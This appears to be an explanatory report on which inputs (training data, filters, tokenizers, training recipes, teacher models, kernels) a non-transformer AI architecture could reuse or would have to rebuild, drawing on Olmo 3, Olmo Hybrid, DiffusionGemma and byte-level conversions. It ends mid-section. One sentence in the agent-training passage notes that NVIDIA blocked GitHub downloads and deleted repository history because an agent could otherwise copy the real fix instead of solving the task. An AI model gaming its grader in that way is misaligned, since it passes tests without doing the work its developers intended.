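# What a new AI architecture would have to rebuild besides compute

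## What does an AI model need besides compute, and what counts as a new architecture?

An AI model's architecture specifies which operations the model applies to an input, in what order, and how it turns the result into an output. Since 2017, the transformer has become the architecture behind most systems that read and write text, including chatbots and agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands and reading the results). Researchers keep proposing alternatives, and some may be more capable with the same computing power. But a new architecture would not start with everything that developers have built for the transformer. Over nine years, they have cleaned text, worked out training recipes, built practice tasks and tests, and written fast software, mostly with transformers in mind.

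A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. This is called autoregressive generation. The model gives a text of L tokens the probability p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_L | x₁ … x_{L−1}), which is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

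A transformer passes tokens through a stack of layers, and its characteristic operation is attention. For every token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and mixes their values, giving the most weight to the closest matches. This lets the word "it" take on information from a noun several sentences back. Because each token is compared with all the earlier ones, doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Nearly all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which suits GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once. Compute is the amount of such calculation a developer can afford, usually counted in GPU-hours. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers used in those multiplications. Inference is running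 the finished model.

### From raw text to a working agent

Olmo 3, a family of transformers from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is convenient to follow because Ai2 released its data, code and intermediate versions as well as the final models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple rules about spam, length, odd symbols, repetition and language removed 84.6 percent of them. Removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion. Small classifiers then sorted these into 24 topics, each with 20 levels of quality.

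To decide how much of each topic to use, the team trained many tiny models, with 30 million parameters each, on different mixtures and chose the mixture with the best predicted scores. It then added academic papers, code and encyclopedias, which brought the final mix to 5.9 trillion tokens. Besides chips, this step requires the text, the filters and a method for mixing.

A model needs a tokenizer to turn text into tokens. Developers commonly build one with byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), readers train a tokenizer as the first step of building a model. Ai2 instead adopted an existing tokenizer derived from OpenAI's cl100k.

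Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model reads text and predicts each next token, and an optimizer adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. This requires a training recipe, which includes the size of these adjustments (the learning rate), how that size changes over the run, and how many tokens the model reads between adjustments (the batch size). Ai2 used twice the peak learning rate and twice the batch size for its 32-billion-parameter model as for its 7-billion-parameter model. Pretraining also requires fast software. Ai2 used custom kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU, for attention and the final prediction layer. The 7-billion-parameter model trained at 7,700 tokens per second on each GPU, about 43 percent of the chip's theoretical maximum.

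A shorter stage, midtraining, added 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code, questions with answers, and worked reasoning. Other AI models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, wrote or rewrote much of this material, so access to strong existing models is also an input. In one test, the researchers added the special tokens that separate chat turns, and the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 49 to 0. The model had begun to print those tokens in its answers, which disrupted the automatic reading of the answers. Ai2 held the special tokens back until supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training. The last stage of base training then raised the amount of text the model could handle at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens.

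Post-training turns the base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Ai2 did this in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates good answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs in which one answer is better than the other. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data for Olmo 3 at 45 billion tokens, under one percent of the pretraining total. But post-training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 9 of 56 days, because the team ran each step several times to find settings that worked. Ettinger and colleagues explain that those settings cannot yet be derived from theory for a given base model.

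The 56 days on 1,024 GPUs would have cost about $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That figure excludes the search for the recipe, which Ai2 had already found on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. A newcomer with the same chips but no recipe would have to do some version of that search.

Evaluation continues throughout this work. Ai2 assembled a suite of 43 tasks for base models and used 23,000 scores from 70 outside models to help group them. It also identified which tests give a usable signal when the model is still very small, and removed some that were mostly noise. Ai2 used scores on this suite to choose the topic mixture and later the midtraining data, so a bad benchmark would have harmed the model long before the final evaluation. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the same stages for an open model trained entirely on AMD GPUs, so this order of work is not unique to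 Ai2 or to one maker's chips.

Turning an assistant into an agent takes more work. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the process in detail for a model with 550 billion parameters. An agent learns in RL environments, which are tasks with a workspace and a scoring rule. NVIDIA used environments for terminal commands, office work, software engineering, web search and more. To train a software engineering specialist, the team let the model work in a copy of a code repository for up to 200 turns, then ran hidden tests that returned a pass or a fail. The team also had to delete the repository's later history and block downloads from GitHub, since an agent could otherwise have copied the real fix. NVIDIA trained more than ten such specialists and used them as teachers to score the main model's output token by token.

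Deployment needs an inference engine, the software that runs a model for many users at once; vLLM is a widely used open-source example. As a transformer generates text, the engine stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. NVIDIA also shrank the model's numbers from 16 bits to about 5 on average, after testing which kinds of layer could tolerate lower precision. RL training needs the engine too, because the model generates all its own attempts. In NVIDIA's RL runs, 56 percent of software failures came from the generation engine and 36 percent from the sandboxes and tools that the agents used.

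### Why the other inputs could matter

Money can buy GPUs for any architecture, and the leading companies already own very large numbers of them. If someone found a design that needed much less compute than today's models for the same ability, there would be a compute overhang, meaning that developers would already have far more compute than the design needed and could scale it up at once. The other inputs might then be the only thing delaying its use at full scale. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, expects little delay because most of the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT went into scaling up. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also expects little delay. Others think that the recipes, environments and software would take long enough to rebuild that the jump would be much less sudden.

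### Three kinds of architecture change

How much a new design inherits depends on how far it departs from the old one. Alexander pictures AI methods as an evolutionary tree, with branch points at neural networks (1950s), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and step-by-step reasoning (2024), and asks where a future system would branch off from today's models. The tree also applies to the inputs a model needs. A design that branches off late can use most of what developers have built since 2017, but much of that may be irrelevant to one that branches off at deep learning. This section distinguishes three kinds of change.

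Layer replacement swaps some attention layers for another kind of layer and leaves the rest of the process unchanged, including the prediction of text one token at a time. The usual substitute is a recurrent layer, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text and updates it at each token, so its memory does not grow with the text. A model with both kinds of layer is called a hybrid model. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes the attention layers as retrieving particular items accurately and the recurrent layers as tracking a changing state.

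*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) is the clearest example of a hybrid model, because Ai2 built it as a near-twin of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. In three out of every four layers of Olmo 3, attention covers only the last 4,096 tokens. Ai2 replaced those layers with a recurrent type, Gated DeltaNet, and kept full attention in the others. Hybrids have also been built at much larger scales. NVIDIA's has 550 billion parameters, and *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) describes another with hundreds of billions, which has one standard attention layer after every seven layers that need less compute.

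Some new architectures change how the model generates its output. An autoregressive model runs once for each token and, according to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026), never revisits a token it has written. A diffusion language model fills in many tokens together over several passes. The idea comes from image generators, which start from noise and gradually remove it. Google released DiffusionGemma, an open model of this type, on June 10, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google open-sources speedy DiffusionGemma text diffusion model* (2026).

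Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes the method. In training, a program corrupts clean text by keeping each token with probability κ and otherwise replacing it with a random draw from the vocabulary. As the noise level rises, κ falls from 1 to 0. The network learns to predict the clean tokens from the corrupted ones. In use, the model first processes the prompt in the ordinary way and fills a KV cache. It then starts from a block of 256 random tokens and improves the whole block on each pass, with attention running both backward and forward inside the block. After about 12 passes on average, the finished block joins the cache and the next block begins. The model generates about 1,500 tokens per second on a single GPU and about 20 tokens per pass, compared with 3 to 6 per pass for the best shortcuts available to autoregressive models.

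DiffusionGemma is still a transformer. Google made it by converting the finished Gemma 4 model, using less than a tenth as many training tokens as Gemma 4 needed, with some loss of quality. A diffusion model with recurrent layers would be a larger change, so the three kinds of change can occur separately or together.

Changed learning concerns how and when the system learns. Today's models stop learning when training ends, except for what they can pick up from the text in their context. In test-time training, part of the network keeps updating its own parameters while it reads. *Modular TTT* (2026) is a recent example that uses conventional inputs. The researchers trained on ordinary English text, using OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 tokenizer, to predict the next token, then ran standard benchmarks. A system that learned mainly from its own experience, instead of from imitating text, would belong to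 the same category but differ much more from today's models. Test-time training provides little evidence about what such a system could reuse.

### Four outcomes for each input

An input carries over if developers can use it unchanged when the architecture changes. Olmo Hybrid's pretraining data, for instance, was almost identical to Olmo 3's. Developers have to re-tune an input if it still does its job but its settings or contents need new experiments. In Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, Nathan Lambert of Ai2 reports that the Olmo 3 post-training recipe gave mixed results on the hybrid, and that existing datasets would need careful adapting.

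Developers have to rebuild an input when the new design still needs its function but the existing version does not fit. Lambert's example is the open-source inference software, whose kernels for the new layers were so immature that he expected another three to six months of work. Some inputs are not needed at all. Ai2's Bolmo models, for example, read raw bytes, so they don't need the usual vocabulary of word pieces. The technique appeared in *Nature* in October 2026.

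The outcome for each input depends on the particular architectural change. For example, DiffusionGemma keeps a KV cache for all the text it has finished. In Olmo Hybrid, the attention layers still need a KV cache, but the recurrent layers need a store of a different shape. The table lists the inputs roughly in the order a developer meets them, with the last column left blank for the verdicts.

| Input | What it consists of | Verdict |
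|---|---|---|
| Training text and filters | Web pages, papers and code, with the rules and classifiers that select them | |
| Tokenizer | The vocabulary and the program that splits text into it | |
| Pretraining recipe | Learning rates, batch sizes, layer layout, data mixture, order of stages | |
| Kernels and training software | Hand-tuned GPU programs and the code that spreads training over many chips | |
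| Existing strong models | Teachers that write, rewrite or score training examples | |
| Post-training recipes | Settings and data for imitation, preference tuning and reinforcement learning | |
| RL environments | Tasks with workspaces, tools and sandboxes | |
| Graders | Hidden tests, answer checkers and models that judge answers | |
| Benchmarks | Test suites that steer decisions during development and measure the result | |
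| Inference software | Engines, KV caches and methods for shrinking a model's numbers | |
| Experienced teams | People who know which settings fail, and why | |

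## Can the training text, its filters and the tokenizers be reused?

Much of the work on training text doesn't depend on the transformer, because developers do most of it before any model trains on the text. Ai2's pipeline for Olmo 3 is open enough to show where the model's design starts to matter.

### From web archive to training mix

A parser first stripped the page code from the archived web pages, and Ai2's rules then removed most of the pages. Ettinger and colleagues describe three passes for removing copies. The first compared hashes, short fingerprints that match when two documents are the same. The second used MinHash, which gives similar documents similar fingerprints, to catch pages that differ only in a header or footer. The third searched inside documents for passages of 500 or more bytes that also occurred elsewhere and cut the extra copies, which removed 14 percent of the remaining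 text.

| Step | Web documents left | What the step examines |
|---|---|---|
| Collect archive snapshots | 252.6 billion | Web pages |
| Apply rules on spam, length, symbols and language | 38.8 billion | Characters and words |
| Remove exact copies | 12.8 billion | Fingerprints of whole documents |
| Remove near-copies | 9.8 billion | Fingerprints that tolerate small differences |
| Cut repeated passages | 9.7 billion | Long runs of identical bytes |
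| Sort by topic and quality | 9.7 billion, in 480 groups | Words, through small classifiers |
| Choose a mixture | 3.15 billion | Scores of tiny language models |

Only the last step involves a model of the kind Ai2 was building. The other steps would give the same result for a recurrent network or a diffusion model, so the filters and the cleaned text can be reused. A diffusion model doesn't need a special corpus, since the training program corrupts the clean text while loading it.

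The other sources, including academic PDFs that a separate model had converted to text, brought the pool to 9.31 trillion tokens. Ai2 drew its training mix from that pool, with 76 percent from web pages, 14 percent from academic PDFs and 7 percent from code. Other developers follow much the same order. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) lists extraction, filtering, MinHash and quality scoring for a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens. In *CuraWeb* (2026), comparing hashes alone cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

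A newcomer can also skip most of this work. *OPEN-1B* (2026) combined four public corpora into a mix of about 450 billion tokens and relied on the filtering that others had already done, adding only three light filters and no further deduplication. But that model was small, and the leading companies keep their best data private, so a public corpus is a starting point that can't fully replace such data.

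### Does the best mixture depend on the architecture?

To choose its mixture of topics, Ai2 trained tiny models on 3 billion tokens each, then used their results to fit a formula that predicts test scores from the topic proportions. The tiny models had Olmo 3's architecture, so strictly the findings apply only to that architecture.

Repeating the search for a data mixture with a new architecture would take little compute. Ai2's rule of thumb was five tiny models per topic, or 120 models for 24 topics. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so all 120 would take about 0.03 percent of the pretraining compute for the 7-billion-parameter model. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) tested how small the models can be. Mixture rankings from models with at least 15 million parameters were similar to those from models with a billion (rank correlation above 0.89),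 but with 1 million parameters the correlation fell to 0.73.

Chen and colleagues also tested how well an old mixture could be partly reused after the data changed. Over five rounds of adding, removing or revising datasets, they kept the proportions among the unaffected groups fixed and recomputed the others. This kept 95 percent of the gain from a full recomputation and needed 74 percent fewer runs. They did not change the architecture, so the result shows only that a mixture can be updated with fewer runs when the data changes.

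The best mixture of training text probably changes with the model. According to *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), larger models do best with a greater share of knowledge-rich text and less mathematics and code. That finding is about size, not architecture, but a design that stores facts more or less efficiently than a transformer might shift the best mixture similarly.

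Haohai Sun, who leads pretraining at the Chinese developer MiniMax, gives the most direct warning. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun writes that architectures behave very differently on different data distributions, and that an experiment on last month's data mix might give the opposite result today. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's technical report, repeats the point. Sun gives no numbers, so the claim cannot be checked and rests on Sun's experience training very large models of both kinds.

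The controlled evidence points the other way. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, trained a transformer (Llama) and a recurrent model (Mamba) of about 420 million parameters each on several corpora and added public models, for more than 6,000 checkpoints in all. They plotted each checkpoint's error on general text against its error on test questions. The points for any one setup fell on a curve of the form

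L_test ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test,

where L_text and L_test are the two errors, E_text and E_test are the lowest errors that the training corpus allows, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the corpus moved the whole curve. Replacing the transformer with the recurrent model barely moved it, and neither did swapping the tokenizer. So if two architectures train on the same corpus and predict general text equally well, they should do about equally well on the questions. That suggests a corpus that is better for one is usually better for the other, although the researchers did not search for the best mixture for each.

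Results were similar for larger models. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, using the same data and tokenizer for transformers and for recurrent models without attention. The corpus was Nemotron-CC, which NVIDIA had filtered and partly rewritten with language models. In NVIDIA's own tests at this scale, models trained on it scored 3 and 7 points higher on a benchmark average than models trained on two popular public corpora. The main architectural improvement that Allen-Zhu tested on transformers added less, 0.8 to 1.5 points on an average of 13 benchmarks.

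However, the recurrent models matched or beat the transformers on the benchmark average but could not reliably find a birth year stated within the previous 500 tokens. Allen-Zhu kept the data fixed, so the experiment does not show whether different text would have fixed the weakness. It does reveal a flaw in the usual way of choosing data mixtures, because developers tune them to benchmark scores, and the problem did not show up in those scores. Allen-Zhu also found that differences between architectures could nearly disappear at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Tests on many tiny models could therefore miss a real difference in the training text two architectures need.

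For layer replacement, an old data mixture is a good starting point, but it needs re-tuning. Ai2 trained *Olmo Hybrid* on nearly the same data as Olmo 3 and reached the same score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with 49 percent fewer tokens.

### Repetition and long documents

Two other choices depend more clearly on the model, and the first is how often to repeat good text. Ai2 discarded the lowest-quality groups and repeated the best ones up to seven times, a limit it found by experimenting on its own transformers. Diffusion models seem to tolerate more repetition. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), they overtook autoregressive models at every amount of data once both had trained on the same text many times.

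Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, looked for the cause by training models of 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over the same 3 billion tokens. The ordinary model averaged 46.8 across six benchmarks, and the diffusion model averaged 48.1. An ordinary next-token model that saw randomly masked input scored 48.0, which suggests that masking produced nearly all of the gain. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the ordinary model to 51.3. The limit on repetition therefore depends on the training settings at least as much as on the kind of model, and a team with a new design would have to measure it again.

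The other choice is how to pack documents into long sequences. MiniMax trained M2 on 29.2 trillion tokens. The last 9.3 trillion included long-context data, made by joining code files, using long PDFs and packing together documents on related themes. Over this phase, MiniMax raised the context from 8,000 to 32,000 and then 192,000 tokens. Developers leave long sequences until late partly because attention takes more compute per token as sequences get longer. A recurrent layer takes the same compute per token at any length, so Allen-Zhu could train the smallest recurrent models on sequences of 16,384 tokens, while the transformers used 4,096. Developers of a new architecture could use the same documents but might pack them into longer sequences much earlier in training.

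### How a tokenizer works, and what replacing it costs

Byte pair encoding builds a vocabulary by merging symbols that often appear next to each other. It began as a compression algorithm, and *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) traces its adaptation for language models. Computers store text as bytes, which have 256 possible values. If "t" and "h" often occur together, the algorithm merges them into "th", and it may later merge "th" and "e" into "the". The list of merges is the tokenizer. Vocabularies have grown from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to 262,000 in Google's Gemma 3.

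Building a tokenizer doesn't involve the network that will read the tokens, so a recurrent model can use a transformer's tokenizer unchanged, as Allen-Zhu's did. DiffusionGemma also kept the vocabulary of the model it came from.

Changing the tokenizer is in some ways more disruptive than changing a layer. The developer has to encode the whole corpus again, which is routine. The model also needs a new output layer and a new embedding table, which turns each token's number into the values that the layers work on. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the table and the output layer each have 248,320 rows of 5,120 numbers, or about 1.27 billion parameters. A teacher model also can no longer train a student on its token probabilities, because the two no longer have the same list of tokens.

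Some researchers want to drop the token vocabulary because it hides spelling from the model and handles some languages poorly. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *One Byte, One Token* that 64 percent of Qwen3.8's tokens for Chinese Wikipedia were single characters. A model that reads bytes avoids these problems, but its sequences are about four times as long, so ordinary attention has to make roughly 16 times as many comparisons.

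Most byte models therefore group bytes into patches, run the large network once per patch, and use a small network to fill in the individual bytes. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) sorts these designs by how they choose the patch boundaries. Some use patches of fixed length. The Byte Latent Transformer starts a new patch where a small language model's predictions of the next byte are uncertain. According to *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025), it performed about as well as tokenized models at 8 billion parameters. H-Net learns its boundaries along with the rest of the network. According to *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), H-Net can also repeat the grouping, so two stages that each shorten the sequence threefold shorten it about ninefold overall.

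Cheaper designs still lag behind. Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, trained two models of about 350 million parameters on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order, one with patches of four bytes and the other with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. They measured bits per byte,

BPB = −(1/N) · Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | earlier text),

which is the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a text, so lower is better. The tokenized model was ahead by 4.9 percent on prose, 6.1 percent on mathematics and 9.3 percent on code. It also recalled more facts, while the byte model was better at manipulating characters. The gap had been more than twice as wide after 2 billion bytes, so it might have closed further with more training. This was one pair of small models with one random seed.

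Maliyawala and Lisal's most useful finding may be how easily a comparison between tokenized and byte models goes wrong. The tokenized model scored 0.600 on code when both models could look back on the same text. Its score worsened to 0.843 when it was tested on passages longer than those it had trained on, which made the byte model appear to win. A developer who changes the tokenizer therefore also has to rebuild part of the measurement.

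### Converting a finished model to bytes

At the end of 2025, all leading language models still used word-piece tokenizers, according to Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues in *Bolmo* (2025). They suspect that byte models trained from scratch could not keep up with the constant improvements in other models' data and post-training, so they converted a model that already had those improvements.

Bolmo keeps the main transformer of Olmo 3 7B and adds a small recurrent network that reads bytes, a component that decides where patches end, and another small recurrent network that writes bytes. The new parts first learned to reproduce the original model's behavior, and then the whole system trained together. The conversion took 39.3 billion tokens, which Minixhofer and colleagues put at under 1 percent of a typical pretraining budget. Bolmo beat the 7-billion-parameter Byte Latent Transformer by 16.5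 points on science and mathematics questions and stayed competitive with Olmo 3 on standard benchmarks.

A tokenizer can leave traces in a network. A word-piece tokenizer uses later characters to decide where to split text, so it splits "Wor!" and "World!" differently after the "r". Earlier byte models placed boundaries using only the preceding text, which made this behavior hard to copy. Bolmo's boundary component therefore uses one byte of lookahead while processing a prompt. Bolmo also still uses the old embedding table as an aid. A larger byte reader could replace that table, with some loss of speed.

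Zhang and colleagues used no patches. They started from Qwen3.8-27B, a hybrid with 48 recurrent layers and 16 attention layers, and cut its vocabulary to 384 entries for the 256 bytes, special symbols and unused slots. They kept all other weights and continued training. The first phase taught the model how bytes form Chinese characters and words, and the second trained it on encyclopedia text. The model failed all 12 questions that asked for the Chinese equivalent of an English term after the first phase, and answered all 12 correctly after the second.

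Training took 1,430 GPU-hours, and generating data took about 760 more. Together they would cost roughly $5,500 at the price implied by Allen-Zhu's figures, about $2.50 per GPU-hour, not counting some data that came through paid services. The byte model's scores were statistically indistinguishable from the original's on MATH-500, HumanEval+ (a programming test) and MMLU-Pro, and 4 to 6 points lower on some other benchmarks. On a spelling benchmark it scored 84.0, up from the original's 75.2. But it generated Chinese text at about a quarter of the original's speed and took 6.5 times as long to process a 64,000-byte prompt.

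The conversion also caused problems when the model generated text, and each problem needed its own fix. Bytes chosen one at a time can form an invalid character. The usual penalty on repeated tokens stopped working, and 46 percent of the model's answers contained repeated passages.

Both conversions show that a developer can remove the tokenizer from a finished model, so tokenizers are not a lasting barrier, but they don't show that a byte model can be trained from scratch to frontier performance.

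### Existing models as writers, filters and teachers

A team starting today can get help from strong language models with almost any design that reads text, which teams that began work on transformers in 2017 could not.

Models already do much of the filtering and also write some of the training text. For Olmo 3, Google's Gemma 3 screened the PDFs for sensitive personal information. License terms complicated the use of an attractive set of mathematics texts that Llama models had rewritten, so Ai2 had Qwen3 rewrite the same web pages with the same prompt. This produced 5.6 billion tokens, and including them in a short test run raised the GSM8K score by 27.4 points. The output is ordinary text, so a recurrent or diffusion model can train on it too.

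For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA generated 2.83 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages, mostly by having Gemma 4 translate English documents. The model graded each translation from 0 to 100, kept those that scored at least 75, and rewrote the rest. NVIDIA then continued pretraining on 100 billion tokens, a tenth of them Indian-language text, and scores on five Indian-language benchmarks rose by 5 to 10 points.

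Text from another model can still be a poor fit for a model that has finished training. In Zhang and colleagues' pilot runs, a model lost no accuracy when it continued training on its own current answers, but lost 5 to 14 points under four recipes that used other sources. This fits Lambert's remark that existing post-training datasets would need careful adapting for Olmo Hybrid.

A teacher can pass on more than text. In distillation, a student learns to match the probabilities that a teacher gives to every possible next token, which contain more information than the single token that actually came next. NVIDIA distilled each Nemotron 3.5 model for 1 trillion tokens. For the smaller one, it used the teacher's 128 likeliest tokens at each position plus one extra slot for the remaining probability, and minimized

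loss = 0.9 · Σ p_teacher · log(p_teacher / p_student) + 0.1 · (−log p_student(actual next token)).

The second term keeps rare words from disappearing. But the teacher was the next-larger Nemotron 3 model, which has the same mixture of recurrent and attention layers, so this run provides little evidence about a change of architecture.

MOHAWK is a better test because it turns a trained transformer into a recurrent model. According to *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), it first matches how the two models' layers mix information between tokens, then matches their internal values, and finally copies the remaining weights and distills. The process took about 3 billion tokens, and a version that kept 4 of 24 attention layers took 5 billion, compared with trillions for a full pretraining run.

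Conversion does not always work this well. MiniMax took a full-attention model, limited attention to a sliding window in some layers, and continued pretraining for up to trillions of tokens. Every variant got worse at retrieving information. Reusing weights can also give a smaller head start than it seems. In *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), a test model that inherited 5.69 billion parameters from its predecessor reached a given training error after 12.6 billion tokens instead of 21.5 billion. That is 1.7 times as fast, but the difference of about 9 billion tokens is a tiny part of a full run, so the benefit is small unless the lead persists.

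Token probabilities are useful only to a student that has the same vocabulary as its teacher or can translate between the two. Zhang and colleagues cite an attempt to translate through bytes, in which consistent gains were hard to obtain for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Matching internal values is more restrictive, because the student needs layers that correspond to the teacher's. As a design moves further from the transformer, it loses the most efficient teaching methods first, and the text remains usable longest.

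### Learners that do not imitate text

Everything so far assumes that the new system learns by predicting text, whether one token at a time or in blocks. A system that learned mainly from its own experience would use the corpus differently, if at all. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, so it needed no records of human games and no methods for filtering or mixing them.

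A learner of this kind would need a world to act in, a signal of whether it had done well, and enough simulated or real time to practice. Board games provide all three easily. To train it to run a company or plan an experiment, a developer would have to build the practice worlds and decide what counts as success. There is little evidence about what a general learner of this kind would need, because the leading models all start from text.

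A capable system that learns mostly from experience could also learn by reading the cleaned corpus, as people do with books. Deduplication and quality scores would still help it find text worth reading. Mixture proportions and repetition limits would lose their purpose, because the system would choose what to read and when. Existing language models might be more valuable than the corpus, since they could write practice tasks or simulate people for the system to interact with, but any errors in their behavior would become part of the environment it learned from.

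## Must the training recipe be found again?

A developer who has text and a tokenizer still needs a training recipe. If a new design only replaces some layers, most of an old recipe still works, and finding the rest takes a modest fraction of the final run's compute. Diffusion models have needed more work, and the researchers who did it still disagree about some of the results.

### What a recipe contains and how teams find one

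Training starts from random parameters, and initialization sets how large they are. Normalization rescales the signals between layers so that they don't become too large or too small. The optimizer adjusts the parameters using the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would change the error. Most of the teams below used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each parameter's adjustment by the recent size of its gradients. The learning rate usually rises during a short warmup, stays high for most of the run and falls near the end.

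The developer also chooses a batch size and a numerical precision. Storing numbers in fewer bits speeds up the run but adds rounding errors, which caused problems for MiniMax with one of its designs. For a hybrid model, the developer must also choose how many recurrent layers to use for each attention layer and where to put the attention layers.

Nobody can calculate the best settings in advance, and a full-size run costs too much for trial and error. So teams train many small models, fit a formula to the results and extrapolate. This can fail even for a transformer. *YuLan-Mini* (2024) describes settings that looked good on a model with 50 million parameters but made training unstable at the intended size. The team had to apply a set of scaling rules and search again.

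### Carrying a learning rate from small models to large ones

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared two ways to choose the most sensitive setting. One is to fit a law. They trained transformers of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, with seven learning rates each, and extrapolated the results to 500 billion tokens. The best learning rate followed

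η* = 38.46 · N^−0.222 · D^−0.351,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the model lowers the best learning rate by about 14 percent, and doubling the tokens lowers it by about 22 percent.

The other way is to find the best setting on one small model and use a rule to convert it for a large one. The best-known rule is maximal update parametrization, or μP. Under ordinary settings, each adjustment becomes larger relative to the parameters as the layers get wider, so a learning rate that suits a narrow model is too high for a wide one. μP rescales the parameters' initial values and divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by their width. This keeps the relative size of the adjustments the same, so the best base learning rate should also stay the same.

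Zhou and colleagues tested both methods on a mixture-of-experts transformer, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token (here, 1.3 billion of 12 billion). The fitted law gave clearly better scores throughout training. But its constants come from one transformer design, so a developer with a different design would have to fit them again. A transfer rule would save that work if it held for the new layers.

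There was reason to doubt that it would. The theory behind μP does not cover the operations inside Mamba, a widely used recurrent layer, and other researchers had derived special rules for it. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, tested both sets of rules on seven arrangements of attention and Mamba layers. They measured the transfer gap,

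gap = |L(η_small) − L(η_large)| / L(η_large),

where L is the large model's final error, η_small is the learning rate that worked best on the small model, and η_large is the one that works best on the large model. Plain μP gave the same best learning rate at every width for all seven arrangements, a gap of zero. The special rules gave a best learning rate that shifted with width in every arrangement containing Mamba. Plain μP also worked for a copy of NVIDIA's Nemotron-H hybrid design.

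Seo and colleagues attribute the result to AdamW, which scales each parameter's adjustment separately and so keeps attention and recurrent layers in balance even when their gradients differ greatly in size. When they switched to a simpler optimizer without this scaling, the balance between Mamba's memory parameters and the ordinary layers shifted by 235 to 342 percent as the model widened. With AdamW it shifted by about 20 percent, no more than the variation between identical runs.

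The result has limits. The main test used learning rates about three times apart. In a finer test, anything between 0.5 and 1.5 times the best value worked nearly as well, so a gap of zero means only an approximate match. The largest model in the sweeps had 1.24 billion parameters. Another optimizer, Muon, did not transfer under its own recommended scaling. Still, the whole project took about 5,500 GPU-hours, or $11,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, so the inventors of a new layer could afford to repeat it.

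Developers of full-size hybrids have not relied on such a shortcut. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi tuned 35 separate multipliers for Falcon-H1, a family of hybrid models with up to 34 billion parameters. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) used those multipliers as a strong baseline and still searched for a new learning rate for every configuration it tested.

A poor learning rate can cancel out the benefit of a better architecture. Seo and colleagues found that reusing a small model's learning rate without μP raised the larger model's error by 1.1 to 8.7 percent. By comparison, the errors of Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid differed by about 1.4 percent at 7 billion parameters. A team that tried a better architecture with the wrong settings could easily conclude that the architecture was worse.

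### What Ai2 changed for Olmo Hybrid

Olmo Hybrid is the best test of how much of a recipe carries over, because it is a near-twin of Olmo 3 with Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of its layers. Gated DeltaNet keeps a table of numbers S and updates it at each token t:

S_t = α_t · S_{t−1} (I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ

y_t = S_t q_t

The layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v, as attention does. It scales down the whole table by a factor α, changes what it had stored under the key by an amount that depends on β, and writes the new value there. Multiplying the table by I, the identity matrix, leaves it unchanged. The layer then uses the query to read out the result y. Because the new layer takes the same inputs as attention and returns the same kind of output, Ai2 could put it into the old network without redesigning the rest.

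Ai2 made these changes to the recipe:

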